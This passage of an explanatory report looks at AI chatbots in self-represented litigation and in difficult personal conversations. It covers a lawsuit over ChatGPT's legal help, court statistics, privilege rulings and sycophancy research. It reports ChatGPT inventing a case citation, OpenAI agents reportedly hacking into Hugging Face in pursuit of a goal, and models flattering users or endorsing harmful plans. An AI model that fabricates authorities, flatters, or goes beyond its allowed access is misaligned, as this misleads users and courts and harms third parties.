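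Some of the evidence that ChatGPT wrote all this is circumstantial, such as matching phrasing and the same scales-of-justice icons. An invented precedent is stronger evidence. One of Dela Torre's filings relied on *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina, but the citation leads to unrelated employment cases. According to the complaint, when ChatGPT was later given the case name, it summarised the case and repeated the false citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so the model probably attached a real name to a made-up decision.

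The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes its argument that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" that uses statistics to predict words. According to Kalish, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent required for the claims about the settlement and the court process, yet praises it as a tool that advances access to justice. Kalish thinks the company wants the benefit of two conflicting positions. They can be consistent, since a legal textbook is useful and has no intentions, but ChatGPT,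 unlike a textbook, can read a lawyer's letter and write a motion in response.

Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring. Nippon Life has also pointed to OpenAI's report on a 2026 incident in which its agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its models merely predict words. But the behaviour of a swarm of agents in 2026 is weak evidence about a chatbot that answered one woman's questions in early 2025.

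The licensing claim depends less on what ChatGPT intended. Kalish thinks that an unlicensed friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But the insurer sued under a nineteenth-century statute written for individuals, even though a separate Illinois law has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917. It is also unusual that the insurer is suing rather than Dela Torre, since the Illinois court of 1841 wanted to protect people like her from bad advice.

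Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as a question of product design, mainly whether the developer built a system that stops at giving legal information. On this view, more accurate citations or a disclaimer would not have solved the problem. A strict limit might have spared Dela Torre a hopeless motion, but it would also stop a chatbot from telling the tenant that her eviction notice is invalid.

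The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and there seems to be no later ruling on OpenAI's motion.

### More people in court, few of them winning

Far more people now go to federal court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases from the fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in 2025 the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490.

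The court records don't show who used AI, so Shah and Levy looked for patterns that AI would explain. The increase came from people who started lawsuits. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in types of case where people had often gone without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely appeared in fields such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI.

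They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share it flagged rose every year after that, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, who probably wrote most of them, so it doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare against. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes, including household debt and cuts to federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people. It also notes that self-representation rose after the 2008 financial crisis.

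Debt is a poor explanation for the whole increase, because people who fall behind on payments usually end up in court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants didn't rise. The agency cuts are a more plausible explanation for 2025, but the share had already climbed from 11.4% to 14.5% in 2024. AI detectors can be unreliable, particularly with edited text, as Georgetown Law points out, but a tool that flagged only one in 800 old complaints is unlikely to have produced the later increase by mistake. AI probably contributed a good deal, though nobody can say how much.

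The new cases don't seem to turn out much better or worse than the old ones. Shah and Levy found that among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, fewer than 1% were clear wins for the self-represented side, both before and after AI arrived. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, dismissals rose from 60% to 63%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Cases that go to trial usually take longer than 180 days, so these figures miss most trial victories.

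Settlements also rose, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, because there were more cases and the rates stayed the same. Many of the people who settled presumably received something they would not otherwise have had. But the records don't show whether a settlement was worth $500 or $50,000. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it is unclear whether people are getting more access to justice in any meaningful sense.

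Complaints that seem to be written with AI do somewhat worse. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of self-represented plaintiffs in federal court, found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints it flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities but were no more likely to win. They also came more often from people with no earlier case on record, so a few habitual litigants can't have filed them all.

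This doesn't show that AI harmed those cases. Some people may have used AI because every lawyer they asked had turned them down, and a weak claim will probably fail whoever writes it. But the longer lists of citations evidently weren't enough to make weak claims succeed.

### How a legal strategy goes wrong

An easy way to lose a case is to miss a deadline. In California, a tenant has ten court days to answer an eviction lawsuit. If she doesn't answer, she can lose her home without a judge hearing her side. An agent that reads her mail could spot the papers and remind her every morning. To work out the deadline, though, it must know when and how the papers were delivered and which days the court is closed. A chatbot may also give deadlines from the wrong state without any caveat, as Robert Levine's house sale in Florida showed.

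Invented citations are the best-known problem. Legal writing is full of case names followed by numbers, and a language model imitating it can easily generate a citation that looks right but refers to a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers have been caught too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after submitting decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of more than 1,000 court decisions about such material.

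Under federal rules, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, vouches that they have made a reasonable effort to check it. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered Jonathan Karlen, who was representing himself, to pay his opponent $10,000 for a frivolous appeal. Only two of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine. He said that he had paid an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer, and that he had not known the man would use AI.

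A user can look up a citation in a free database such as CourtListener within a minute. But a model can also attach a false summary to a real case, and checking whether the decision supports the argument takes longer. The tenant would need to read the relevant passage herself, or at least have the agent show it next to the sentence that relies on it.

Escalation is less obvious because each step can seem reasonable. A chatbot can write a motion in a minute, but the other side must pay a lawyer to answer it. If Nippon Life's figures are accurate, Dela Torre's filings cost the insurer more than $3,000 each on average. A landlord facing such costs might offer a tenant a better deal, but he might also stop negotiating or ask the judge to make the tenant pay them. Judges can require people who repeatedly file without good reason to get permission before filing again, which could hurt those people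 later if they have a valid claim.

In federal court, both sides are filing more. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, such as motions and orders, in the first 180 days of each case. Between the years before AI and mid-2025, the average rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in self-represented cases and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers. The cases didn't end any sooner. An agent that can file papers on its own could increase filings further, because the user would no longer have to copy and paste.

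A bad strategy can also mean refusing a good settlement, as the break-even calculation for the man suing his former partner showed. People misjudge settlement offers even with professional help. In 2008 Randall Kiser, Martin Asher and Blakeley McShane published a study of about 2,000 Californian cases in which the parties had exchanged settlement offers and then gone to trial, nearly always with lawyers. In 61% of them, the plaintiff got no more from the court than the defendant had offered. This mistake cost plaintiffs about $43,000 on average. An agent therefore doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, but one that agrees with angry plaintiffs would lead even more of them to refuse good offers.

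Failing to accept a settlement offer can also carry a penalty. In federal court, a defendant can make a formal offer that stays open for 14 days. A plaintiff who doesn't accept it and then wins less than the offer has to pay the court costs the defendant incurs after making it. An agent that leaves such an offer among 300 unread emails, or describes it as another low bid, could cost its user money even if she wins.

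### Are conversations with an AI confidential?

People preparing a lawsuit tell their lawyer things they would never tell the other side. In the US, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice. *Work product* protection covers material that a party or their lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on the weaknesses of the case. Courts disagree about whether either applies to chats with an AI.

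A criminal defendant named Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents about his case and later gave them to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the documents, according to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. Privilege did not apply partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and use what Heppner typed, so he could not reasonably expect it to stay confidential. Work-product protection did not apply because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents.

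In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the company she was suing wanted her exchanges with ChatGPT. The judge protected them as work product. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so typing something into it isn't like showing it to the opponent. OpenAI uses the same description of ChatGPT to avoid responsibility in Illinois.

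In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado held in *Morgan v. V2X* that a self-represented plaintiff's work with AI could be protected from disclosure, but ordered him to name the tool he was using. She also restricted uploading the other side's confidential documents to AI services that might keep them or train on them.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers and used Claude on his own initiative, while the plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado represented themselves. People who have a lawyer may therefore risk more by asking a chatbot about their case than people who don't. But none of these decisions binds other courts, so a judge in another state can decide differently.

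Uploading a lawyer's letter, as Dela Torre allegedly did, is particularly risky. Showing such a letter to an outsider can end the privilege that protects it, and a court that follows Rakoff could treat the AI company as an outsider. An agent connected to a user's inbox might read every message from her lawyer without her noticing, so she should exclude those messages before giving the agent access and ask the lawyer which tools are safe to use.

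The danger can arise before a lawsuit exists. Mondaq reports that a California court dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had stolen her trade secrets. She had developed her ideas in its chatbot, and the court found that sharing them with a company that had no duty of confidentiality was incompatible with keeping them secret.

### What people had before

People who would otherwise have no help weigh these risks differently. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got little or no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Many had to rely on court forms, a self-help desk or a search engine.

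The need for help is greatest among people who have been sued. In 2020 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that, where data were available, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended in a *default judgment*, which usually means the defendant never answered and automatically lost. Some of these defendants didn't owe the money, or owed less than the collector claimed. For them, even a mediocre reply filed on time could be far better than none. A tool that only explained the papers and helped complete the court's standard form would avoid most of the dangers of letting an AI choose a legal strategy.

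The disappointing results in federal court are weak evidence about such cases. Shah and Levy point out that state and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation under simpler rules. Their study also found growth only among people who chose to sue. A debtor or tenant who is sued has no such choice, and usually needs to raise one or two good defences, such as a payment the other side failed to record.

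Some people have used AI successfully in legal disputes. In 2025 NBC News reported that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had used ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to appeal after losing an eviction case. She got the eviction overturned and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. Staci Dennett, a small-business owner in New Mexico, used AI to negotiate a settlement over an unpaid debt and estimated that it saved her over $2,000. She told ChatGPT to criticise her arguments like a law professor and kept revising them, which is a good way to counter its tendency to flatter. Similar success stories about government benefits are harder to find.

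As with hospital bills, people who win are more likely to tell a reporter than people who lose. A Georgetown Law piece objects to blaming people who represent themselves for burdening the courts, and notes that debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk. The same writer has argued elsewhere that there is little evidence that legal technology helps people. A debtor can hardly be blamed for using AI to answer one of a debt collector's bulk lawsuits, but it may not help her.

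In a trial published in 2013, James Greiner and colleagues randomly offered tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts either a lawyer for the whole case or limited help, which included instruction and assistance with filling in forms. About two thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one third of those offered limited help. A chatbot that explains and drafts is closer to the limited help. It can't question the landlord in front of a judge or notice in the corridor that the landlord's lawyer wants to settle. But a companion trial in a different Massachusetts court found no clear difference between the two kinds of help, so the value of a lawyer may depend on how much the court helps people who don't have one.

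Research on AI help for lay people has mostly measured what they think of the advice. In three experiments with a total of 288 people, Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) compared legal advice from a language model with advice from lawyers. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. These results show that people may trust a model's legal advice, but they don't establish that this trust is justified.

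No published trial seems to have given an AI system to people with real disputes and followed what happened to them. A legal aid office that already turns most applicants away could run one fairly cheaply. It would offer the system to a random half of the tenants it can't represent, then check a year later how many in each group still had their homes.

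## What is lost or gained when an AI handles a difficult conversation?

The evidence on difficult conversations comes mostly from surveys, interviews and experiments with strangers, because there is no official record of how private conversations turn out. When someone gives a brother bad news about their mother, for example, researchers have no equivalent of the court file that shows how an eviction case ended.

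Suppose a woman has cared for her mother, who has dementia, for three years. Last month her mother left the gas on twice. The woman has decided her mother must move into a care home, and now she has to tell her brother. He lives 300 miles away and once promised their mother she would never end up in a care home.

The woman could *rehearse* the conversation with an agent, ask it to *interpret* her brother's messages, have it *draft* what she wants to say, or let it *send* the message or speak to him. In the first two cases, her brother never sees the agent's work. If the agent drafts the message, he reads its words under her name. If it also communicates with him for her, she may not know what he has been told.

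### How common is each use?

Most of the figures come from dating surveys, and companies that sell dating services paid for many of them. VICE reported that 41% of daters admit to using AI to end a relationship. The figure comes from *41% of Daters Now Use AI to Break Up* (2025), a press release from Wingmate, which sells an AI dating assistant. Wingmate surveyed 1,004 American adults who had already used AI for dating, so the result doesn't show how common this is among daters in general. AI "help" with a breakup could also mean anything from asking whether to leave to copying out a finished message.

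Surveys of how many singles use AI for dating allow a rough correction. Upton-Clark (2025) reported that 26% of about 5,000 American singles surveyed by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute used AI in their dating lives, up from about 6% a year earlier. If Wingmate's 41% held for those AI users, about 11% of singles would have used AI in a breakup. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reported that 54% of 1,008 singles used AI for dating in a February 2026 poll by the matchmaking company Arrows, which would raise the estimate to 22%.

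Drafting seems to be common among people who use AI. In Wingmate's survey, 43% had used it for apologies or other emotionally charged messages. Arrows found that 52% of women and 39% of men used AI to interpret chats and get advice. These are probably percentages of AI users, since only 54% of all respondents had used it for any part of dating. No survey seems to have covered rehearsing, or letting an agent send messages or make calls. The evidence for agents contacting people is still anecdotal, such as the student in Mumbai whose assistant phones his friends.

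Surveys by organisations with no dating product to sell give more modest results. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, surveyed about 1,000 users of dating apps, and nearly half said AI made no difference to their profiles or conversations, according to Fortune (2025). Outside dating, the non-profit Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* reports. There seems to be no comparable figure for adults who turn to chatbots for help with difficult family conversations, such as talking to a brother about a care home.

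### Rehearsing

The woman rehearses by asking the agent to play her brother. The agent might start with "You know what I promised her", and she might find that she has no answer, or that she immediately lists everything she has done since he last visited. She can then start again without having hurt anyone.

Omar Shaikh and colleagues at Stanford tested this kind of practice in 2024 with a system called Rehearsal, which simulates a conflict and lets users see how it might have gone if they had answered differently. Forty people trained either with the system or with lecture material on the same theory of conflict. They then handled a conflict with a person working for the researchers, without AI help. Those who had practised with the simulation used 67% fewer escalating tactics than the others and twice as many cooperative ones. The study was small, and because the test came right after the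 training, it is unclear whether the benefit lasts. The participants also had no history with the person they argued with.

Practice could matter most for people who would otherwise say nothing. According to earlier research reviewed in *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), avoiding the other person tends to leave both sides worse off than saying openly that the relationship is over. An anxious person who rehearses for an hour and then makes the call probably does better than one who stops answering messages.

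However, the simulated brother is only as accurate as the woman's description of him. If she describes him as selfish, the agent will play a selfish man, and she may arrive prepared for a fight he never meant to have. Sycophancy could also make the agent give in too easily. She might learn more by having it play him twice, once furious and once secretly relieved.

### Interpreting messages and hearing one side

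The woman sends her brother a short text saying they need to talk about their mother's care. He replies, "Do what you think is best." He may trust her, or he may not want to be involved. She pastes the reply into the agent and asks whether he is angry.

People ask this sort of question about much lighter matters too. ANU Reporter describes someone who gave an AI a text exchange to find out whether the other person was flirting. An agent interpreting a brother's message has only his words and the user's account of the relationship, whereas an aunt could say that he has written like that since he was 15.

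Friends and relatives can also be poor advisers. One woman told Fu and colleagues that nobody had liked her boyfriend, but nobody said so until she left him. An honest outsider would have been useful to her, but it is unclear whether a language model can be one.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how readily 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, take the user's side. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

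Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people to test the effects of such support. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do, and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other version. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by about half a point, or 10%.

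In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the AI had flattered.

Participants trusted a reply less if the researchers attributed it to an AI instead of a person, but it influenced them just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce its influence either. People also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the AI again, which gives companies little commercial reason to change them.

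The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. In the care home case, an agent could truthfully tell the woman that she has carried this alone for three years. But if it never mentions that her brother is losing his mother too, she may go into the conversation expecting thanks.

These results seem to conflict with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that even a flattering chatbot made people's decisions less extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot with people who decided alone, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, one of which disapproved of what the user had done. Part of the difference between the two chatbots' effects could come from the disapproving one pushing people to apologise. Without a group that used no chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people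 who consult a chatbot make amends less often than people who consult nobody. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral chatbot, but people often took neutral replies as agreement.

The agent is biased toward its user, so if the woman pastes in the exchange as though she were her brother and asks for advice, it will probably take his side. She can then compare the two answers.

### Drafting

The woman's own first draft ends with "not that you've been here to see it". An agent would probably suggest cutting that line, and it would be right.

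There is good evidence that AI suggestions can improve the tone of a message. In a trial published in 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues at the University of Washington recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support network, and gave some of them AI suggestions while they wrote to people in distress. Their replies expressed 19.6% more empathy than replies written without help, and the gain was 38.9% among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, notes that the trial found no sign of overreliance on the tool. The empathy scores measure only the wording of the replies, though, and can't show whether anyone in distress felt better.

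Recipients may also stop appreciating the better wording once they suspect it came from an AI. In an experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), people who chatted using suggested replies wrote faster and more positively, and their partners felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partner of using suggested replies thought worse of that partner. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) similarly reports that AI-generated answers created more closeness than human ones, but only when they were labeled as human.

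In the largest set of experiments on this question, Claessens, Veitch and Everett at the University of Kent asked 3,935 British people, across six studies, to judge someone who had used AI for a task. The tasks ranged from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that participants mostly thought worse of people who used AI, especially for personal messages. They saw the sender of an AI-written personal message as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

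The penalty for using AI persisted when people admitted using it, gave good reasons for it, or finished the work themselves. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that it also persisted when the writing was good. The researchers think people treat effort as a sign of caring, so a message that took little effort suggests that the sender doesn't care much.

Disclosure still seems better than getting caught. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people who compared the two directly preferred open use of AI to secret use. But senders have an incentive to hide their use, because secrecy does them no harm if nobody finds out, and 22% of Wingmate's respondents said they use AI without telling anyone.

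Labelling a message as AI-assisted may also change what it reveals about its sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this with short messages about a badly received event plan. In one, the sender apologised for suggestions that had gone wrong, and in another, the sender blamed the reader. Some participants saw a note saying that AI had helped write the message. The paper reports that they learned less about the sender's moral character than participants who saw no note. A kind apology would therefore earn the sender less credit, and a nasty message might do them less damage.

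People can judge AI use by their own families and partners much more generously than these experiments suggest. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had all used AI for advice on communicating. A few found it insincere when others did the same, and one called it "a perfunctory act", but most saw it as a sign of effort. One participant, Kelly, learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, and "almost wanted to cry" because her mother was trying so hard to get closer.

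The two findings are compatible. Claessens and colleagues asked participants about strangers who used AI, and the participants knew little else about them. Kelly knew her mother, and her mother had asked for advice on how to reach her, which is different from having software write to her. The interviewees also used AI, so they would naturally judge the habit kindly.

Senders may feel uncomfortable too. Researchers writing for PsyPost say that using AI to ghostwrite heartfelt messages has a negative psychological effect on the sender. The woman could avoid most of these problems by letting the agent point out what will hurt her brother and then rewriting the message herself. She could also tell him that she asked an AI for help because she was afraid of saying it badly.

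### Does it matter who writes the apology?

Battisti (2025) argues in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* that there is sometimes something wrong with an AI-written apology. People's disapproval of such apologies doesn't prove this, because people dislike many harmless things.

Battisti gives the example of Jamie, who has quarrelled with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies and sends them. They express what Jamie means better than Jamie could, and the couple make up. Battisti considers whether Jamie's fault was secrecy, laziness or a lack of commitment, and finds each explanation incomplete. Kia might have been unhappy even if Jamie had told her. Some people make up after a quarrel with hardly any effort, and nobody blames them. And Jamie may be fully committed to Kia, because an insecure person might turn to ChatGPT precisely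 when the relationship matters a great deal.

Battisti's own explanation starts from two kinds of obligation. *Outcome-based obligations* require only that the job gets done. If he has promised his partner to mow the lawn and does it badly, he can pay a gardener. *Authenticity-based obligations* require a particular person to do the job. If his partner's sister has died, he can't pay a psychologist to comfort her in his place, even if the psychologist would do it better.

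An act meets the second kind of obligation only if the person goes through the thinking and feeling it requires, and the act fits the character their partner has come to know. Battisti calls this *second-person authenticity* because the partner, not the person acting, judges it. Even if ChatGPT had learned to write exactly like Jamie, the apology would fail the first condition because Jamie didn't work out what to say.

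A notice to a landlord is an easy case for this theory. The landlord needs the right date, the right address and proof of delivery, and the tenant doesn't owe him the effort of writing it personally. An agent can write the whole notice, provided it gets the notice period right.

An apology to a partner or brother shows that the speaker understands what they did and why it hurt. If an AI model supplied that understanding, the speaker may not have it and may do the same thing again. The recipient therefore has a practical reason to care where the understanding came from, apart from any feelings about authenticity.

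Condolence notes are harder to classify. People have long relied on stock phrases and printed verses, and a bereaved colleague won't judge the writing. In *The illusion of empathy*, people rated the authenticity of messages about a terminal illness or a birth. Messages they believed a close friend had written scored 3.78 on average, compared with 2.35 for a florist and 2.08 for an AI, and the difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant overall. So an AI-written note to a colleague may do little worse than a bought card. A close friend would expect more, such as the sender's memory of being taught to drive by the man who died, which the model can't supply.

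In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University sent students a message of comfort after a shooting at another university, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT. Students were outraged and the university apologised. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, an administrator would normally write such a letter by adapting similar ones, and the missing human author isn't the main concern. This view fits Battisti's theory fairly well, because students can hardly expect an administrative office to grieve with each of them.

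One objection is that people have always asked friends what to say. Battisti judges help from friends and from AI by the same standard. He accepts help that makes someone think, such as questions about what the quarrel was really about, but sees a problem when either a friend or ChatGPT dictates the message. He considers AI a bigger threat mainly because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse.

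His first condition also seems to tie the thinking too closely to the writing. A man who has lain awake for a week over what he did has thought about it, even if he then asks an agent to help with the wording. Another man could type "sorry if you were upset" himself in ten seconds without thinking about what he did.

Battisti says AI could strengthen the relationship of a couple who don't share a first language, because translation lets them argue and make up on more equal terms. He is not a native English speaker himself, and he used ChatGPT to check the language of his paper. This is acceptable by his standard because the arguments are his own.

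Disability raises a more serious objection. A person with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know exactly what she wants to tell her son but be unable to find the words. Requiring her to write the message herself would shut her out of the conversation. It makes more sense to ask whether the message expresses what she has decided to say, and whether she can check it. In a small 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, 11 autistic people strongly preferred a chatbot's advice on problems at work to a human adviser's. However, a coach who reviewed the chatbot's advice thought some of it was poor, so the participants' preference doesn't show that the advice helped them.

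The results from Kent suggest that others could think less of disabled people who use such help. A recipient may not know why the sender used AI, and participants in those experiments didn't fully excuse it even when the sender had a good reason.

### When the agent sends the message

Suppose the woman approves a message to her brother and lets the agent send it and handle his replies. He writes back, "Has she fallen again?" The agent has read the hospital's letters, so it tells him about a fall in March that his sister had kept from him. He phones her, furious, before she knows what the agent has told him.

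Each of the agent's steps was accurate, but the timing was bad because the agent couldn't see that he was in a meeting and didn't first ask how much he wanted to know, as doctors learn to do before giving bad news. A sister on the phone would have heard the alarm in his voice and stopped to reassure him. The agent also just reported the fall, which she needed to explain.

People were already having difficult conversations from a distance before AI agents could handle them. Fu and colleagues cite a 2015 Pew report in which 27% of teenagers had broken up with someone by text message. But those teenagers had at least written the texts and knew what they said, which may not be true of someone who lets an AI agent handle the conversation.

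The agent also can't answer for its words the way a person can. If the woman's brother asks what she meant by "we have run out of options", the agent can generate an explanation, but only she has a relationship with him to repair. She may have to defend or take back a sentence she has never read. If he then learns that he has been arguing with software, he may also doubt her earlier messages.

The brother could also use an agent of his own. The two agents might then settle the date of the move and the division of the fees before the brother and sister had spoken to each other. This would be a relief for some estranged siblings, and divorcing couples already use lawyers partly for the same reason. But these two will have to visit the same care home for years, and leaving the talking to agents would probably leave their quarrel unresolved.

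An agent can still help in such a case by finding an hour when both siblings are free, sending the brother the care homes' fees and inspection reports, and telling the cousins the new address afterwards. In Battisti's terms these are outcome-based obligations, and someone who has nursed a parent for three years has good reason to delegate them.

### Abuse, grief and suicidal thoughts

What looks like an ordinary quarrel can be part of one partner's control over the other. A woman asks an agent to help her apologize to her husband for coming home an hour late. She doesn't mention that he checks her phone and keeps her bank card, perhaps because she has come to think of this as normal. An agent that only does what she asks will write a good apology and help her placate him.

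Sycophancy can work against the user here, because the model may agree that it was all her fault. Asking her to consider his point of view, the usual remedy for one-sided advice, would make things worse. A better response would be to ask what happens when she comes home late, and to tell her about a domestic violence service if the answer is alarming.

The agent could also be working for the abusive partner. A man whose former girlfriend has blocked him might ask for a tender message to change her mind, and an agent with an email account could keep trying other ways to reach her. Cheng and colleagues gave the 11 models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and harm to relationships, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. Models therefore often approve of harmful conduct if the user describes it as his own plan. Most of the statements had nothing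 to do with stalking, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would help this man.

Timing can also affect safety. Domestic violence specialists consider the period around a separation especially dangerous. If a woman asks an agent to tell her husband that she is leaving, and the agent sends the message immediately, he may read it before she has somewhere to go. He could find out even earlier if her conversation with the agent is saved on a shared tablet.

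Grief is a more mixed case. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man says ChatGPT answered him like someone who "genuinely cared about the loss of my father". He opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden. His friends may have been willing to listen, but many bereaved people stop talking after a few weeks because they think others have heard enough.

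An agent that answers other people may fail to recognise grief, because people often express it as anger. If the brother writes, "You've buried her already", an agent might reply with the dementia assessment and the date of the gas incident. Those facts would support his sister's decision without responding to what is upsetting him.

The worst mistake would be to miss a sign that someone is thinking of suicide. Suppose the brother writes at two in the morning, "Don't worry, you won't have to deal with me much longer either." An agent that summarises the night's mail might report only that he is still upset about the care home. His sister, who remembers how he was after his divorce, would phone him immediately if she read the message herself.

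Jared Moore and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem in 2025. A user said he had just lost his job and asked about tall bridges nearby, and some chatbots simply answered the question. AI companies have worked on such failures since, and newer models may do much better. But the person at risk in that test was the user. There seems to be no published test of agents that handle messages from someone else who may be in danger. An agent in that position has less information, and its task is to deal with the user's mail. It should at least show the user the original words whenever a message hints at death, violence or fear, since a false alarm would take only a few seconds to check.

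### Do people lose the skill?

The hypothesis of *social offloading* is that people who let an AI read and answer their messages will get worse at dealing with other people, just as people who leave arithmetic to a calculator may get worse at arithmetic. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert, told TIME (2026) that people are using AI "to run their social life" and that it is shifting the "relational bedrock of society". This is an informed opinion, but no study seems to have followed people over months or years to see whether their social skills decline.

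*The Machine Speaks* examines a philosophical version of the worry, about what happens to people's self-knowledge and relationships when they let machines speak for them. Someone who struggles to put a feeling into words often discovers what the feeling is. After four attempts at a message, the woman might realise that she is less angry with her brother than ashamed of giving up. If an AI gave her a finished draft, she might never find out.

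The experiments so far don't measure lasting loss of skill. The title of the paper by Cheng and colleagues says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but they measured whether people wanted to use the model again after a single exchange. Sharma's volunteers showed no overreliance, though their trial was also short. In Shaikh's study, people who had practised with an AI did better when they then handled a conflict without it.

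The closest evidence for decay comes from school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered hints instead of answers, or without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

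If the same is true of conversations, an agent that writes every awkward message could weaken its user's ability to write one, but an agent that plays the brother so the user can practice could strengthen it. The comparison is loose, because a student solves dozens of equations a week, while most people tell a sibling something like this once or twice in their lives. A person who has avoided such talks for years has little skill to lose and may gain some if the agent gets them to call.

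## Does delegation weaken people's control over their own decisions?

Skill is only one part of control over a decision. *Autonomy* is a person's ability to make their own informed decisions in line with their values. Nobody can measure autonomy directly, but it has parts that are easier to check, which a difficult medical choice can illustrate.

Early prostate cancer has no single best treatment. A British trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% of the men had died of the cancer, with no clear difference between the groups. Surgery left more men with leaking urine, but the cancer spread in about 9% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% in each of the other two groups.

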